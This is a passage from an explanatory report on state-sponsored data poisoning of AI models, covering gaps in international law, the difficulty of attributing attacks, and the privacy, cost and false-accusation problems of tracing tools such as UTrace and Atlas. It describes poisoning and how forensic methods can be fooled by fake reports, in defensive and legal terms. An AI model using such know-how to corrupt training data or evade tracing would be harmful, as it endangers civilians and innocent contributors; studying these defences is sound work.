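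States have most reason to poison data in peacetime, long before anyone uses the resulting model, but the laws of war apply only once a conflict starts and do not cover earlier preparations. White also distinguishes poisoning from traditional sabotage. Contaminated fuel soon damages particular vehicles, whereas a poisoned dataset may spread from military systems to hospitals and be impossible to remove completely.

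Other rules do apply in peacetime, including the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. But a state generally breaches that ban only by using coercion, which would be hard to show if it had merely published misleading pages that foreign developers chose to download. Human rights law may protect affected civilians, though White notes that it has limited reach across borders.

White proposes drawing on the Martens Clause, a principle from 1899 under which people keep the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty applies. On this view, a state should not corrupt data if it can foresee that this will endanger civilians, even in peacetime. The conventional view is that the clause applies only within the law of armed conflict. White accepts that extending it would not produce detailed rules or solve the problem of identifying the attacker.

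Identifying the state behind a poisoning attack is hard because a state is generally responsible only for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Tracing poison to a server in a certain country does not prove such a link, and tracing it to a particular person does not either without evidence of who gave the orders. Forensic tools that analyse a model can't provide that evidence, so it would have to come from intelligence services, witnesses or seized documents.

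### The costs of tracing

The records that make tracing possible can expose the people in the data. UTrace scores whole contributors partly because scores for individual examples could reveal who was in the training set. It still has to keep a compressed gradient for every example, possibly after privacy law has required the contributor to delete the original. Rose and colleagues present this as an advantage because an investigation can go ahead without the original data, but a patient who had asked for deletion might object to the gradient being kept.

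Companies also want to protect their data as a trade secret. Atlas lets them encrypt their datasets and disclose only hashes and signed records. This keeps the content confidential, but it also prevents auditors from judging whether the data is poisoned.

The computing time depends on how much privacy the participants want. For CIFAR-10, preparing UTrace's records under encryption took 374 hours if the servers could be trusted to follow the procedure and 1,372 hours if they could not. Each trace then took less than four minutes on a fast local network, but up to about six hours over a simulated long-distance connection. Large organisations can afford this computing, along with the audits and warranties that Penningtons recommends. A small supplier may not be able to, and a volunteer has little reason to try. If buyers insist on these terms, they may have fewer suppliers and depend more heavily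 on each one.

False accusations are the most serious harm to innocent contributors. Suppose ten organisations train a model together and investigate 10,000 errors, ten of which result from poison supplied by one of them. Suppose also that, for each error, the tracing method has a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing any given contributor and, if poison caused the error, a 50% chance of catching the guilty one. These rates are roughly UTrace's for *Witches' Brew* with one attacker. The method would accuse each honest organisation about ten times and the guilty one about 15 times, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

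Someone could also cause a false accusation on purpose by submitting a fake report. UTrace and CodeTracer assume that people who report bad outputs are honest. Rose and colleagues suggest using cryptography to verify reports, and Gao, Quan and colleagues recommend having a person review them before an investigation begins. A reviewer can reject an obvious fake, but would find it much harder to recognise a malicious report of a real error, chosen because it resembles a competitor's data.
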